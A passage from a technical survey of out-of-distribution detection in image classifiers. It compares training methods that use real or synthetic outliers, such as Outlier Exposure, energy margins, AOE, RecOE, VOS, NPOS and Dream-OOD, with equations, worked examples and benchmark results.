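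Evidence from other losses is also mixed. Label smoothing, which makes the features of each class cluster more tightly, improved near-OOD detection in experiments by Winkens and colleagues. But ELogitNorm, which Ding and colleagues designed to keep the features from collapsing, detected near-OOD images better than LogitNorm, though the spread of the features is not the only difference between the two losses.

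A compromise is to draw classes together without letting them collapse. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, analysed a weighted sum of the two contrastive losses:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{sup}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{self}}$$

Here $L_{\text{sup}}$ pulls together different images of the same class, and $L_{\text{self}}$ is the instance-level loss. Lee and colleagues proved that, if the space has enough dimensions, the best arrangement lies on a path between two extremes. At $\alpha = 0$ each class is a single point, and at $\alpha = 1$ all images are equally far apart. In between, suitable values of $\alpha$ and the temperature keep some variation within each class, while images of the same class remain at least as similar to each other as to those of other classes. In their experiments, such settings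 improved transfer to new datasets. If lost detail is the problem in near-OOD detection, these settings should improve that too, but the experiments did not measure it.

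## Training on real outlier images

The losses in the previous sections use only ID images, so they affect the network's response to unfamiliar images indirectly. *Outlier Exposure* adds images from outside the ID classes to the training data and trains the network to assign equal probability to every class for these images. The auxiliary outliers need no labels, so developers can take them from any large public collection. The method relies on the network generalising this behaviour to unfamiliar images outside the collection.

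### The uniform target

If an image belongs to none of the $K$ classes, no class deserves more probability than another. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, therefore used the uniform distribution as the target for outliers. With $N$ ID images $x_n$ and $M$ outliers $x'_m$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{OE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(k \mid x'_m)\right)$$

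The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is also cross-entropy, but its target gives every class equal probability instead of marking one as correct. For images, $\lambda$ is set to 0.5.

With three classes, the prediction (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) on an outlier gives a penalty of 2.03. A uniform prediction gives the minimum penalty, $\log 3$, or 1.10. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the logit $f_k$ is $p_k - 1/K$, which is 0.57 for the first class and −0.28 for the other two. Training lowers the largest logit and raises the others until all three are equal.

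The penalty depends on the probability of every class, not just the top one. The prediction (0.500, 0.499, 0.001) has a much lower MSP than the one above, but its penalty is 2.77 because the negative logarithm of a probability rises steeply near zero. This is reasonable, since ruling out a class is also a form of confidence, and it makes the penalty useful as a detection score. When Hendrycks and colleagues used it instead of the MSP, the average AUROC of a network trained on Tiny ImageNet rose from 92.2% to 95.5%.

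In their main experiments they trained ordinary classifiers and then fine-tuned copies with outliers, mostly for 10 epochs. The outliers for the CIFAR networks came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, and those for larger photographs came from the full ImageNet, with about 22,000 classes. They removed the CIFAR images from the first collection and the ImageNet-1K images from the second. The AUROCs in percent, all with the MSP, were:

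| ID dataset | All test sets: ordinary | All test sets: with outliers | Most similar test set | Ordinary | With outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 | 800 other ImageNet classes | 72.8 | 97.9 |

The averages rose sharply, although three of the eight test sets for each CIFAR network contained only noise or computer-generated blobs. The CIFAR-100 and Places365 networks hardly improved on the outliers most similar to their training images. The Tiny ImageNet network improved more, perhaps partly because of cropping. The dataset's creators cropped each picture around the object, so outliers without the same cropping would have been easy to recognise.

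Training from scratch with outliers worked better than fine-tuning with them. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 34.9% for the ordinary network, 9.5% after fine-tuning and 6.2% after training from scratch. These figures use the reversed version of FPR95, which counts rejected in-distribution images.

### Other losses for the same outliers

Liu and colleagues used outliers to separate the energies of familiar and unfamiliar images. Their loss adds two penalties to cross-entropy, which keep the energy $E(x)$ low for ID images and high for outliers:

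$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\max\bigl(0,\,E(x_n)-m_{\text{in}}\bigr)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\max\bigl(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'_m)\bigr)^2\right]$$

An ID image incurs no energy penalty if its energy is below $m_{\text{in}}$, and an outlier incurs none if its energy is above $m_{\text{out}}$. With $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$, an image with an energy of −11 incurs a penalty of 144 if it is ID and 36 if it is an outlier, before multiplication by $\lambda = 0.1$. (The paper swaps the candidate values for the two margins, presumably by mistake, because the loss needs $m_{\text{in}}$ to be lower.) The two penalties constrain the level of the energy, which cross-entropy does not determine, and they need not change the classification.

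In Liu and colleagues' own test on CIFAR-10, with six far-OOD test sets, the average FPR95 was 3.3% with energy margins and 8.5% with Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100, it was about 10.6 points lower with energy margins. Later results favour Outlier Exposure. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list an average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 of 18.2% for energy margins and 13.8% for Outlier Exposure, and on ImageNet-1K of 66.9% and 61.9%. The two papers used different outliers and test sets, and may also have differed in how carefully the margins were chosen. Liu and colleagues chose theirs from twelve combinations using validation data.

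Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control (OECC), which Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps the uniform target but measures the distance to it differently:

$$L_{\text{OECC}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1\,(A-\bar p)^2 + \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k}\left|\frac{1}{K}-p(k \mid x'_m)\right|$$

Here $A$ is the classifier's accuracy on the training images and $\bar p$ is its average MSP on them. The middle term penalises overconfidence, such as being 99% confident but right only 95% of the time. The last term adds up absolute differences, so a probability near zero no longer dominates. It is 1.13 for the prediction (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and 0.66 for (0.500, 0.499, 0.001), whereas Outlier Exposure penalises the second prediction more.

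Outliers can also be used to train a "none of these" class. The network gets $K+1$ outputs, and every outlier is labelled $K+1$. Hendrycks and colleagues found that such a class benefited from outliers but detected less well than a uniform target. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) trained both versions with the same network and schedule, found little difference between them, and explained why.

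### What the losses estimate

Suppose an image $x$ is drawn at random from a mix of equal numbers of ID images and outliers. Let $\pi$ be the probability that $x$ came from the ID set, and $q_k$ the probability that it belongs to class $k$ if it did. The simplest detector is a binary classifier trained to separate the two sets, and its ideal output is $\pi$.

Outlier Exposure with $\lambda = 1$ has an expected loss at $x$ of

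$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\pi q_k + \frac{1-\pi}{K}\right]\log p_k$$

because the target is the class label with probability $\pi$ and uniform otherwise. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average target, so the ideal prediction is the expression in square brackets. Its largest entry, the MSP, is

$$\frac{1}{K} + \pi\left(\max_k q_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The score from a network trained with Outlier Exposure therefore combines the binary classifier's output $\pi$, the probability that an image is in-distribution, with how clearly the image belongs to one class. Training with energy margins gives a score that depends only on $\pi$. The ideal score, which is the negative energy, is linear in $\pi$ and equals $5 + 18\pi$ for margins of −23 and −5. Adding an extra class for outliers allows either kind of score. One minus the extra class's probability is $\pi$, and the largest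 probability among the other classes is $\pi \max_k q_k$, where $q_k$ is the probability of class $k$ given that the image is in-distribution.

The binary score and the Outlier Exposure score can rank images differently. Suppose there are ten classes, and one image has $\pi = 0.9$ and a highest class probability of 0.5, while another has $\pi = 0.6$ and a highest class probability of 0.9. The binary score ranks the first image higher. Outlier Exposure ranks the second higher, with a score of 0.58 against 0.46 for the first.

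Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate a weakness of Outlier Exposure with a classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the correct prediction for a photograph of that side gives each country equal probability. If the outliers are poker chips, Outlier Exposure trains the network to make the same uniform prediction for them, so it cannot distinguish the chips from that side of the coin. A network with an extra class for outliers can distinguish them because it assigns the chips to that class and divides the probability for the coin among the countries.

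The derivation describes a perfect network with unlimited data, so they tested it on CIFAR. The outliers were about nine million photographs from OpenImages, shrunk to CIFAR's size. The FPR95 figures in percent, averaged over seven test sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100 and shown separately for the other CIFAR dataset, were:

| Training and score | CIFAR-10: average | CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100 as OOD | CIFAR-100: average | CIFAR-100: CIFAR-10 as OOD |
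|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MSP | 53.01 | 60.43 | 67.57 | 80.55 |
| Outlier Exposure, MSP | 15.20 | 54.05 | 35.03 | 84.64 |
| Energy margins, energy | 18.59 | 65.60 | 35.91 | 92.76 |
| Extra class, one minus its probability | 18.83 | 72.00 | 31.14 | 93.94 |
| Extra class, best other class | 16.52 | 55.16 | 33.32 | 84.50 |

The losses give similar average results, even though the energy network was fine-tuned for only 10 epochs and the others trained with outliers for 100. Over five pairings of ID dataset and outliers, mean FPR95 was 19.5% for Outlier Exposure and 19.3% or 19.6% for the extra class, depending on the score, compared with 60.8% for ordinary training. Training with outliers seems to matter more than which of these losses is used.

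The pattern is clearer in the near-OOD columns, where the two scores that estimate only $\pi$ do much worse than an ordinary classifier and those that include class confidence stay close to it. Because the two CIFAR datasets share a picture style, a network that separates one of them from OpenImages partly by style will accept images from either as ID. In one network with CIFAR-100 as ID, the binary output had an AUROC of 47.8% against CIFAR-10, slightly worse than guessing, but 97.4% against house numbers.

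Training on outliers can also improve the classifier's features. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary cross-entropy while training a separate output on the same features to recognise outliers. No loss term trained the classifier to be less confident on outliers, yet its average FPR95 with the MSP fell from 53.0% to 29.3%. The average FPR95 hardly changed on CIFAR-100.

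### Which outliers help

The variety of outlier images matters more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends more than the AUROC on whether images flagged as OOD really are OOD. The area was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Cutting the 80 million web pictures to 50,000 made almost no difference. A CIFAR-100 classifier that had only CIFAR-10 as outliers hardly improved.

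The outliers need not resemble the OOD images that appear later. A classifier of house numbers got better at rejecting emojis and photographed letters after training on ordinary web pictures. But the outliers must not be too easy to recognise. When Hendrycks and colleagues used ID images with added noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at rejecting other OOD images. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as outliers. It wrongly accepted only 0.03% of house numbers but 61% of CIFAR-100 images, about as many as an ordinary network. They warn that even shrinking the outliers by a different method from the ID images can make them recognisable enough to spoil the training.

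The source of the outliers matters. CIFAR is a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, so outliers from that collection share its style and the network has to distinguish them by content. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, Outlier Exposure had an FPR95 of 26.1% with those outliers and 54.1% with outliers from OpenImages. Because 80 Million Tiny Images contained offensive pictures, its creators have since withdrawn it, so the best early results used outliers that researchers should no longer use.

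Favouring hard outliers, on the grounds that easy ones may add little to training, has had mixed results. In Hendrycks and colleagues' trial, giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest OOD images but slightly worsened detection of noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested NTOM, a method that trains an extra class on outliers of a chosen difficulty. With CIFAR-100 as ID, NTOM had a better average FPR95 than Outlier Exposure (32.6% against 34.9%) but a worse average AUROC (88.5% against 91.7%). When CIFAR-10 images were the OOD inputs, its AUROC was only 62.4%, compared with 79.5% for Outlier Exposure and 75.3% for an ordinary network. The NTOM network had a different architecture, which may account for some of the gap.

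*POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) adds randomness to the selection. It keeps a probability distribution over possible boundaries between ID and outlier features, draws one boundary at random in each round, and trains with energy margins on the outliers closest to it. The random draws also bring in outliers that would not be selected using the current best boundary. In the results that Shen and colleagues list, POEM barely changed the average FPR95 compared with energy margins alone, from 18.2% to 17.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.9% to 67.8% on ImageNet-1K. The outliers for CIFAR-10 came from Tiny ImageNet, whose training set has only 100,000 images, and selection helps less when the pool is small.

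Another way to get hard outliers is to blend them with familiar images. *MixOE* averages an ID image and an outlier pixel by pixel and averages their targets in the same proportion. A blend of 70% dog and 30% outlier gets a target of 0.73 for "dog" and 0.03 for each of nine other classes, so confidence should fall gradually as an image moves away from the ID classes. Its inventors had narrow sets of similar classes in mind, such as species of bird. On broader datasets it has not helped. Shen and colleagues report an FPR95 of 13.6% on CIFAR-10, practically the same as Outlier Exposure, and 70.1% on ImageNet-1K, which is 8 points worse. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, measured a near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 88.7% for MixOE and 94.8% for Outlier Exposure. (Methods that generate outliers from the ID data alone are the subject of the next section.)

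### Pools that contain familiar images

A large collection of unlabelled images is likely to include some from the ID classes. If CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset, a dog picture in the outlier pool has a uniform target, even though the labelled dog pictures have the target "dog".

The formula for the ideal prediction gives a rough estimate of the damage. With a weight of $\lambda$ on the outlier term, $\pi$ is the density of ID images at $x$ divided by that density plus $\lambda$ times the density of outliers. Suppose a fifth of the pool consists of ID images with the same mix of classes as the training set, and $\lambda = 0.5$. For a clear image of a dog, $\pi$ is then $1/(1+0.1) = 0.91$, and the ideal confidence falls from 1 to 0.92. This loss is small, but a real network also has to fit contradictory targets for nearly identical images, and the ID images in the pool are wasted as training data.

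*Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposes Unsupervised Dual Grouping (UDG), which sorts the unlabelled pool during training by clustering its images together with the labelled ones. If labelled images of one class make up a large enough part of a cluster, UDG gives that class's label to the unlabelled images in the cluster and adds them to the ID training set. It uses the remaining unlabelled images as outliers, with a target that assigns equal probability to every class.

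This rule has only two outcomes, so every familiar image that the clustering misses becomes an outlier. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds a third. It computes an energy score for each unlabelled image, treats images above an upper threshold as ID and those below a lower threshold as outliers, and discards those in between. This makes both groups purer, but the discarded images are ambiguous and probably include many of the near-OOD examples most useful for training. A contrastive loss then pushes the two groups apart in feature space, and a final round of training fits the network to the selected images.

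### AOE: softer targets

The uniform target gives every class the same probability, even though an outlier such as a school bus has more in common with a truck than with a cat. Wan and colleagues argue that the target therefore shrinks the differences between class scores too far, which they call *over-softening*.

Their method, AOE, replaces the uniform target with a flattened version of the network's own prediction. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before applying softmax:

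$$q_T(k \mid x') = \frac{e^{f_k(x')/T}}{\sum_{i} e^{f_i(x')/T}}$$

For the prediction (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and $T = 2$, the target is (0.68, 0.16, 0.16). Under a uniform target, one training step reduces the gap between the first two logits in proportion to 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. With the softer target, the force is 0.85 − 0.52 = 0.33. The network learns $T$ during training by minimising

$$L_{\text{AOE}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\left[D(q_T, U) + D(p, q_T)\right]$$

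where $U$ is the uniform distribution, $p$ the prediction on an outlier and $D$ a measure of the difference between two distributions, averaged over the outliers. The first $D$ favours a high temperature and the second a low one. On CIFAR-100, $T$ settled between 1.5 and 2 and then fell slowly. It plays no part after training.

The theory behind AOE is weak. Wan and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far apart the average MSPs of ID images and outliers can be. The bound depends on the mean and variance of the gap between an outlier's two largest logits, and they argue from it that training shouldn't shrink that gap too much. But the gap can't be negative, so when its mean is zero its variance is zero too, and the bound is then at its highest, apart from a remainder term. The bound therefore gives no reason to avoid uniform predictions. The softer target also slows the shrinking but doesn't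 stop it, because flattening changes any prediction that isn't already uniform.

The experiments are more persuasive. Wan and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and the OpenOOD test sets. With the MSP as the score and $T$ trained jointly with the network, the AUROCs in percent were:

| ID dataset | Near-OOD: ordinary | Near-OOD: Outlier Exposure | Near-OOD: AOE | Far-OOD: ordinary | Far-OOD: Outlier Exposure | Far-OOD: AOE |
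|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 94.82 | 95.64 | 90.73 | 96.00 | 97.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 88.30 | 88.32 | 77.76 | 81.41 | 86.04 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 84.51 | 85.57 | 90.13 | 88.21 | 89.24 |

AOE improves on Outlier Exposure in every column, but usually by about one point. On ImageNet-200, both methods are worse than ordinary training at detecting far-OOD images. AOE's one large gain, on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, is 4.6 points with the ResNet-18 but 0.8 with a WideResNet and 0.9 with a DenseNet.

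A control experiment casts doubt on the explanation. Wan and colleagues gave the outliers random labels, which cannot reflect resemblance between classes such as buses and trucks. On far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 81.4% with uniform targets, 83.6% with a random class for each outlier, 84.1% with random soft targets and 86.0% with AOE. About half of AOE's gain therefore came simply from not using uniform targets. On CIFAR-10, random targets were slightly worse than uniform ones on far-OOD images, so the resemblance between classes may matter more there. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that AOE loses its advantage when the outliers have little in common with any ID class, because the flattened predictions are then nearly uniform.

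### RecOE: one subspace for each kind of image

Shen and colleagues' method, RecOE, uses outliers to shape the features instead of the class probabilities. It learns two sets of $k$ perpendicular directions in feature space, one that captures how ID features vary and one that does the same for outliers. These are the columns of two matrices, $U_{\text{in}}$ and $U_{\text{aux}}$. The *reconstruction error* is the part of a feature vector $z$ that a set of directions cannot express:

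$$E_{j}(x) = \lVert z - U_{j}U_{j}^\top z \rVert^2, \qquad j \in \{\text{in}, \text{aux}\}$$

Before this step, RecOE scales the features to length 1 and subtracts the average of the ID or outlier features, depending on which matrix it applies. The score is $S(x) = E_{\text{aux}}(x) - E_{\text{in}}(x)$. For example, take a three-dimensional space where the ID subspace is the first axis and the outlier subspace is the second, and ignore the difference between the two averages. The vector (0.8, 0.3, 0.2) has $E_{\text{in}} = 0.13$ and $E_{\text{aux}} = 0.68$, so its score is 0.55 and it looks like ID data. The vector (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) has $E_{\text{in}} = 0.82$ and $E_{\text{aux}} = 0.05$, so its score is −0.77.

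Training adds three terms to cross-entropy. The first makes each subspace fit its own images, and the second reduces the overlap between subspaces. The third penalises an image if the wrong subspace reconstructs it with an error below a margin, which is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet-1K. A feature of length 1 can be at most 2 away from the average, which makes the largest possible error 4, so the penalty always applies on ImageNet-1K.

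On CIFAR-10, RecOE cut the average FPR95 of Outlier Exposure from 13.8% to 4.4%. On ImageNet-1K, with outliers from ImageNet's other classes, FPR95 fell from 61.9% to 36.3% and AUROC rose from 81.6% to 91.1%. Mahalanobis++, a recent post-hoc score, reached 49.5% and 88.1% there without any outliers, on a network with an ID accuracy of only 68.7%, compared with 75.7% for RecOE's. RecOE's FPR95 also varied widely between test sets. It was 7.9% on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, and 55.1% on textures, where Mahalanobis++ scored 5.7%.

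The second subspace helps less than one would expect from the design. With only the ID subspace, FPR95 on ImageNet-1K was 38.2%, 1.9 points worse than with the full method, but the full method's results varied by 2.0 points between runs. Removing the penalty for fitting the wrong images had a larger effect, raising FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 4.4% to 29.2%.

### When FPR95 and AUROC disagree

Shen and colleagues also tried a harder setting, in which 100 ImageNet classes were in-distribution and 800 others supplied the outliers. Compared with Outlier Exposure, RecOE improved the FPR95 from 69.17% to 63.57% but worsened the AUROC from 85.78% to 80.78%.

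Both measures come from the same curve. Let $F(u)$ be the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts a share $u$ of ID images. Then

$$\text{FPR95} = F(0.95), \qquad \text{AUROC} = 1 - \int_0^1 F(u)\,du$$

FPR95 is the height of the curve at one point, and the AUROC is 1 minus the curve's average height. RecOE has the lower FPR95 but the higher average, at 19.2% against 14.2% for Outlier Exposure, so the two curves must cross. Thresholds that accept more than 95% of ID images can explain at most 1.5 points of the difference in averages, because Outlier Exposure accepts at least 69% of OOD images there and no detector can accept more than 100%. RecOE therefore accepts more OOD images on average at stricter thresholds.

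FPR95 and AUROC can rank two detectors in opposite orders, as an invented example shows. Detector A scores 70% of OOD images just above the threshold, higher than the lowest 5% of ID images but lower than the rest, and scores the other 30% below every ID image. Its FPR95 is 70% and its AUROC is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 = 96.5%. Detector B accepts only 60% of OOD images, but their scores are spread evenly among those of the accepted ID images. The other 40% score below every ID image. Its FPR95 is better, at 60%, but its AUROC is worse, at 0.6 × 0.475 + 0.4 = 68.5%. Because the OOD images that B accepts score as high as the accepted ID images, a threshold strict enough to reject them would also reject many ID images.

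The same explanation applies to NTOM's results on CIFAR-100, where it has a better FPR95 but a worse AUROC than Outlier Exposure. The better detector depends on the threshold a system uses. In the test with 100 ImageNet classes, both detectors accept more than 60% of OOD images at the usual 95% threshold. A developer might well choose a stricter threshold, where Outlier Exposure performs better on average.

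## Training on outliers made from the training data

Outlier Exposure needs a suitable collection of real outliers, which may not exist for an unusual subject such as microscope slides. The alternative is to make synthetic outliers, either images or feature vectors, from the ID images. The network then learns to recognise these synthetic outliers as out-of-distribution.

Synthetic outliers can't fill the whole space of possible outliers, so it matters where they lie. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, illustrated this with two classes of points inside a square 100 units wide. They trained a small network to classify the points and to give both classes equal probability on 100 outliers. When the outliers were scattered over the whole square, the network stayed overconfident in the area around the two classes.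 When all 100 were in an inner square 40 units wide, it was confident only on the classes themselves, even though the outer parts of the large square had contained no outliers.

The inner square has 16% of the area, so the same number of outliers covers it about six times as densely. This advantage grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, a box 2.5 times as wide has about 9,500 times the volume, and images have thousands of dimensions. Outliers close to the ID data also mark where the network's confidence has to fall. Lee and colleagues' intuition is that low confidence spreads outwards from there. But Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network generally becomes confident again on inputs scaled up far enough, so low confidence can't spread without limit.

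### A generator trained with the classifier

Lee and colleagues added a penalty to cross-entropy that measures how far the prediction on an outlier is from uniform. It differs only by a constant from the Outlier Exposure penalty, which came a year later. Their outliers come from a *generative adversarial network* (GAN). This consists of a generator $G$, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that an image is real. An ordinary generator learns to make images that get a high probability from the discriminator. Lee and colleagues gave theirs an additional goal:

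$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\bigl[\log D(x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{G}\bigl[\log(1-D(x))\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{G}\bigl[\text{KL}[U \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid x)]\bigr]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}$ and $\mathbb{E}_G$ are averages over real and generated images, $U$ is the uniform distribution and $\beta$ is a weight. The term with $1-D(x)$ falls as the generated images look more real, and the last term falls as the classifier becomes less certain about them. A typical picture of a truck makes the last term large, and pure noise makes the other large, so the generator should settle on images at the edge of the training data. The classifier uses these as its outliers. The three networks train in turn, and the discriminator's step raises the objective. This invalidates Lee and colleagues' argument that training must converge because every step lowers the objective.

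The method lowered FPR95 on pictures of scenes from 86.0% to 60.9% with CIFAR-10 as ID, and from 53.7% to 1.1% with house numbers as ID. It also did better than badly chosen real outliers. Training the CIFAR-10 network on house numbers as outliers raised FPR95 on the scenes to 89.5%. However, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was a poor starting point, with an ID accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 41% on the scenes, which is worse than guessing. Lee and colleagues also used 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose $\beta$ and the learning rate.

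### Unlikely points in feature space

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) retested the GAN in *VOS*, with CIFAR-10 as ID. In a WideResNet, its average FPR95 was 37.3%, better than the 51.1% for the MSP of an ordinary network, but in a DenseNet it was 83.7%, worse than the MSP's 48.7%. They argue that generators are hard to train because images have so many dimensions, and they make outliers from features instead.

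Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS) models the features of each class as a Gaussian with its own mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. It re-estimates both from recent training features as the network changes. It then draws 10,000 random points from each Gaussian and keeps the one with the lowest density as an outlier.

In two dimensions, the least likely of 10,000 Gaussian points lies about three times as far from the mean as a typical point. With 512 features, as in a ResNet-18, it is only about 12% farther away, because nearly all points of a high-dimensional Gaussian lie at a similar distance from the mean. If the features are Gaussian, VOS therefore makes outliers just beyond the edge of a class, where they should be most useful. But a slightly unusual ID image can also lie almost that far out.

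The final layer turns an outlier vector $v$ into logits in the same way as real features, so $v$ has an energy $E(v)$. A small extra network $\phi$ converts the energy into a probability of being ID:

$$p_{\text{ID}}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\phi(E(x))}}$$

The loss adds a binary classification task to cross-entropy:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \beta\left[-\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log p_{\text{ID}}(x_n) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \log\bigl(1-p_{\text{ID}}(v_m)\bigr)\right]$$

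The network learns $\phi$, so nobody has to choose the two energy margins that Liu and colleagues needed for real outliers. At test time, $p_{\text{ID}}$ is the score.

On CIFAR-10, training with VOS's synthetic outliers gave a small advantage over the best post-hoc method in the comparison, which scores an ordinary network by checking correlations between features. Over six far-OOD test sets, the average FPR95 in the WideResNet was 24.9% for VOS, 27.3% for the post-hoc method and 33.0% for the energy score of an ordinary network. In the DenseNet, it was 22.5% for VOS and 23.1% for the post-hoc method.

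Du and colleagues' comparison of ways to make outliers covered only object detection, where a network locates and labels several objects in each picture. VOS had an AUROC of 88.7%, random noise vectors 86.0%, the GAN 83.7%, and pixel-by-pixel blends of ID objects at most 64.0%. The energy score without training on outliers also had 83.7%, so random noise vectors achieved almost half of VOS's gain. Outlier Exposure with real images did best, at 90.2%.

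### Dropping the Gaussian assumption

Features are often not Gaussian, as Sun and colleagues found when they proposed the nearest-neighbour score. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, therefore use distances to neighbours to decide where the edge of the data is. Their method, NPOS, ranks the stored training features of each class by the distance to their $k$-th nearest neighbour and takes those with the largest distances as boundary points. Around each boundary point $h(x_i)$ it draws many candidates

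$$v \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(h(x_i), \sigma^2 I\bigr)$$

and keeps the candidate that is farthest from its own $k$-th neighbour among the training features.

The procedure is a shortcut for rejection sampling. Adding Gaussian noise to a random training feature is equivalent to drawing a point from a smoothed estimate of the ID density. One could get outliers by drawing many such points and discarding those where the density is above some limit. Most points would land in dense regions and be discarded, so NPOS starts from training features in sparse regions.

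NPOS also changes the classification loss. Its logits are cosine similarities between an image's features and a prototype for each class, and it divides them by their norm as LogitNorm does. To separate the two changes, Tao and colleagues gave VOS the same classification loss. They fine-tuned part of CLIP, a large model pretrained on images with captions, and tested it on plants, scenes and textures. The averages in percent were:

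| Training | 100 ImageNet classes: FPR95 | 100 ImageNet classes: AUROC | ImageNet-1K: FPR95 | ImageNet-1K: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, nearest-neighbour score | 17.91 | 95.16 | 42.19 | 90.97 |
| VOS | 19.16 | 95.69 | 43.24 | 90.86 |
| VOS with the new classification loss | 15.08 | 96.77 | 41.32 | 91.19 |
| NPOS with cross-entropy | 17.94 | 95.75 | – | – |
| NPOS | 5.76 | 98.74 | 37.93 | 91.22 |

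On 100 classes, NPOS's new way of making outliers lowers FPR95 from 15.1% to 5.8%, but only with the new classification loss. With cross-entropy, NPOS has the same FPR95 as the nearest-neighbour score on a network trained without outliers. On all 1,000 classes, NPOS has an AUROC 0.03 points higher than the improved VOS, with better results on plants and textures and worse results on both sets of scenes.

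The result on 100 classes also depends on the number of candidates around each boundary point. FPR95 is 19.3% with 600 candidates, 5.8% with 1,000 and 10.6% with 1,400. A developer with no OOD images to test on would have trouble finding the best number.

Tao and colleagues also trained networks from scratch. On CIFAR-100, NPOS had an average FPR95 of 40.8% and an AUROC of 89.1%, compared with 68.2% and 79.0% for VOS. CIDER, which also uses prototypes but no outliers, scored 46.9% and 87.7% in its own paper, with the same kind of network and the same five OOD datasets. Most of NPOS's lead over VOS may therefore come from tighter classes. Like CIDER, NPOS did poorly on Places365 scenes, where its AUROC was 73.7%, compared with 81.1% for the MSP of an ordinary network and 94.0% for VOS.

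### From features to pictures

People cannot tell from a feature vector what an outlier looks like. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) turns such vectors into pictures with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Nobody can write a description of every unfamiliar object, so the paper's method, Dream-OOD, works with the vectors into which the model converts words.

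Dream-OOD first trains an image network to place each training image close to the word vector for its class name. The loss has the same form as CIDER's compactness loss, with the word vectors as fixed prototypes. Dream-OOD then samples outliers at the edge of the image features, as NPOS does. For the class "hen", for example, it finds a vector somewhat outside the region of hens, rescales it to the length of the word vector for "hen", and substitutes it for that word's vector in the prompt. Stable Diffusion generates a picture from this prompt. A classifier then trains on the ID images and the generated pictures with a loss like that of VOS.

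With 100 ImageNet classes as ID, Dream-OOD had an average FPR95 of 38.8% and an AUROC of 92.0%. AUROC was 90.0% for both VOS and the MSP of an ordinary network, 89.0% for NPOS and 67.0% for Lee and colleagues' GAN. ReAct, a post-hoc method that caps unusually large feature values, had an FPR95 of 41.2% and an AUROC of 91.6%. Dream-OOD's AUROC was 0.4 points higher than ReAct's, a difference as large as the standard deviation between runs. This is a small gain for the effort of generating images, although developers can inspect them.

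These figures also suggest that the large gain from NPOS in the earlier test came partly from a weak baseline, though the papers may differ in other ways. Tao and colleagues had trained on 100 ImageNet classes and used OOD images from the same four sources, and NPOS had an AUROC of 93.9% against 79.5% for the MSP. In the Dream-OOD comparison, NPOS is slightly worse than the MSP. The ordinary network in that comparison was also more accurate, with an ID accuracy of 87.6% instead of 84.2%.

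Dream-OOD also relies on more than the ID images. It uses Stable Diffusion, which was trained on five billion captioned pictures that probably included many objects like those in the OOD test sets.

### Outliers that show familiar classes

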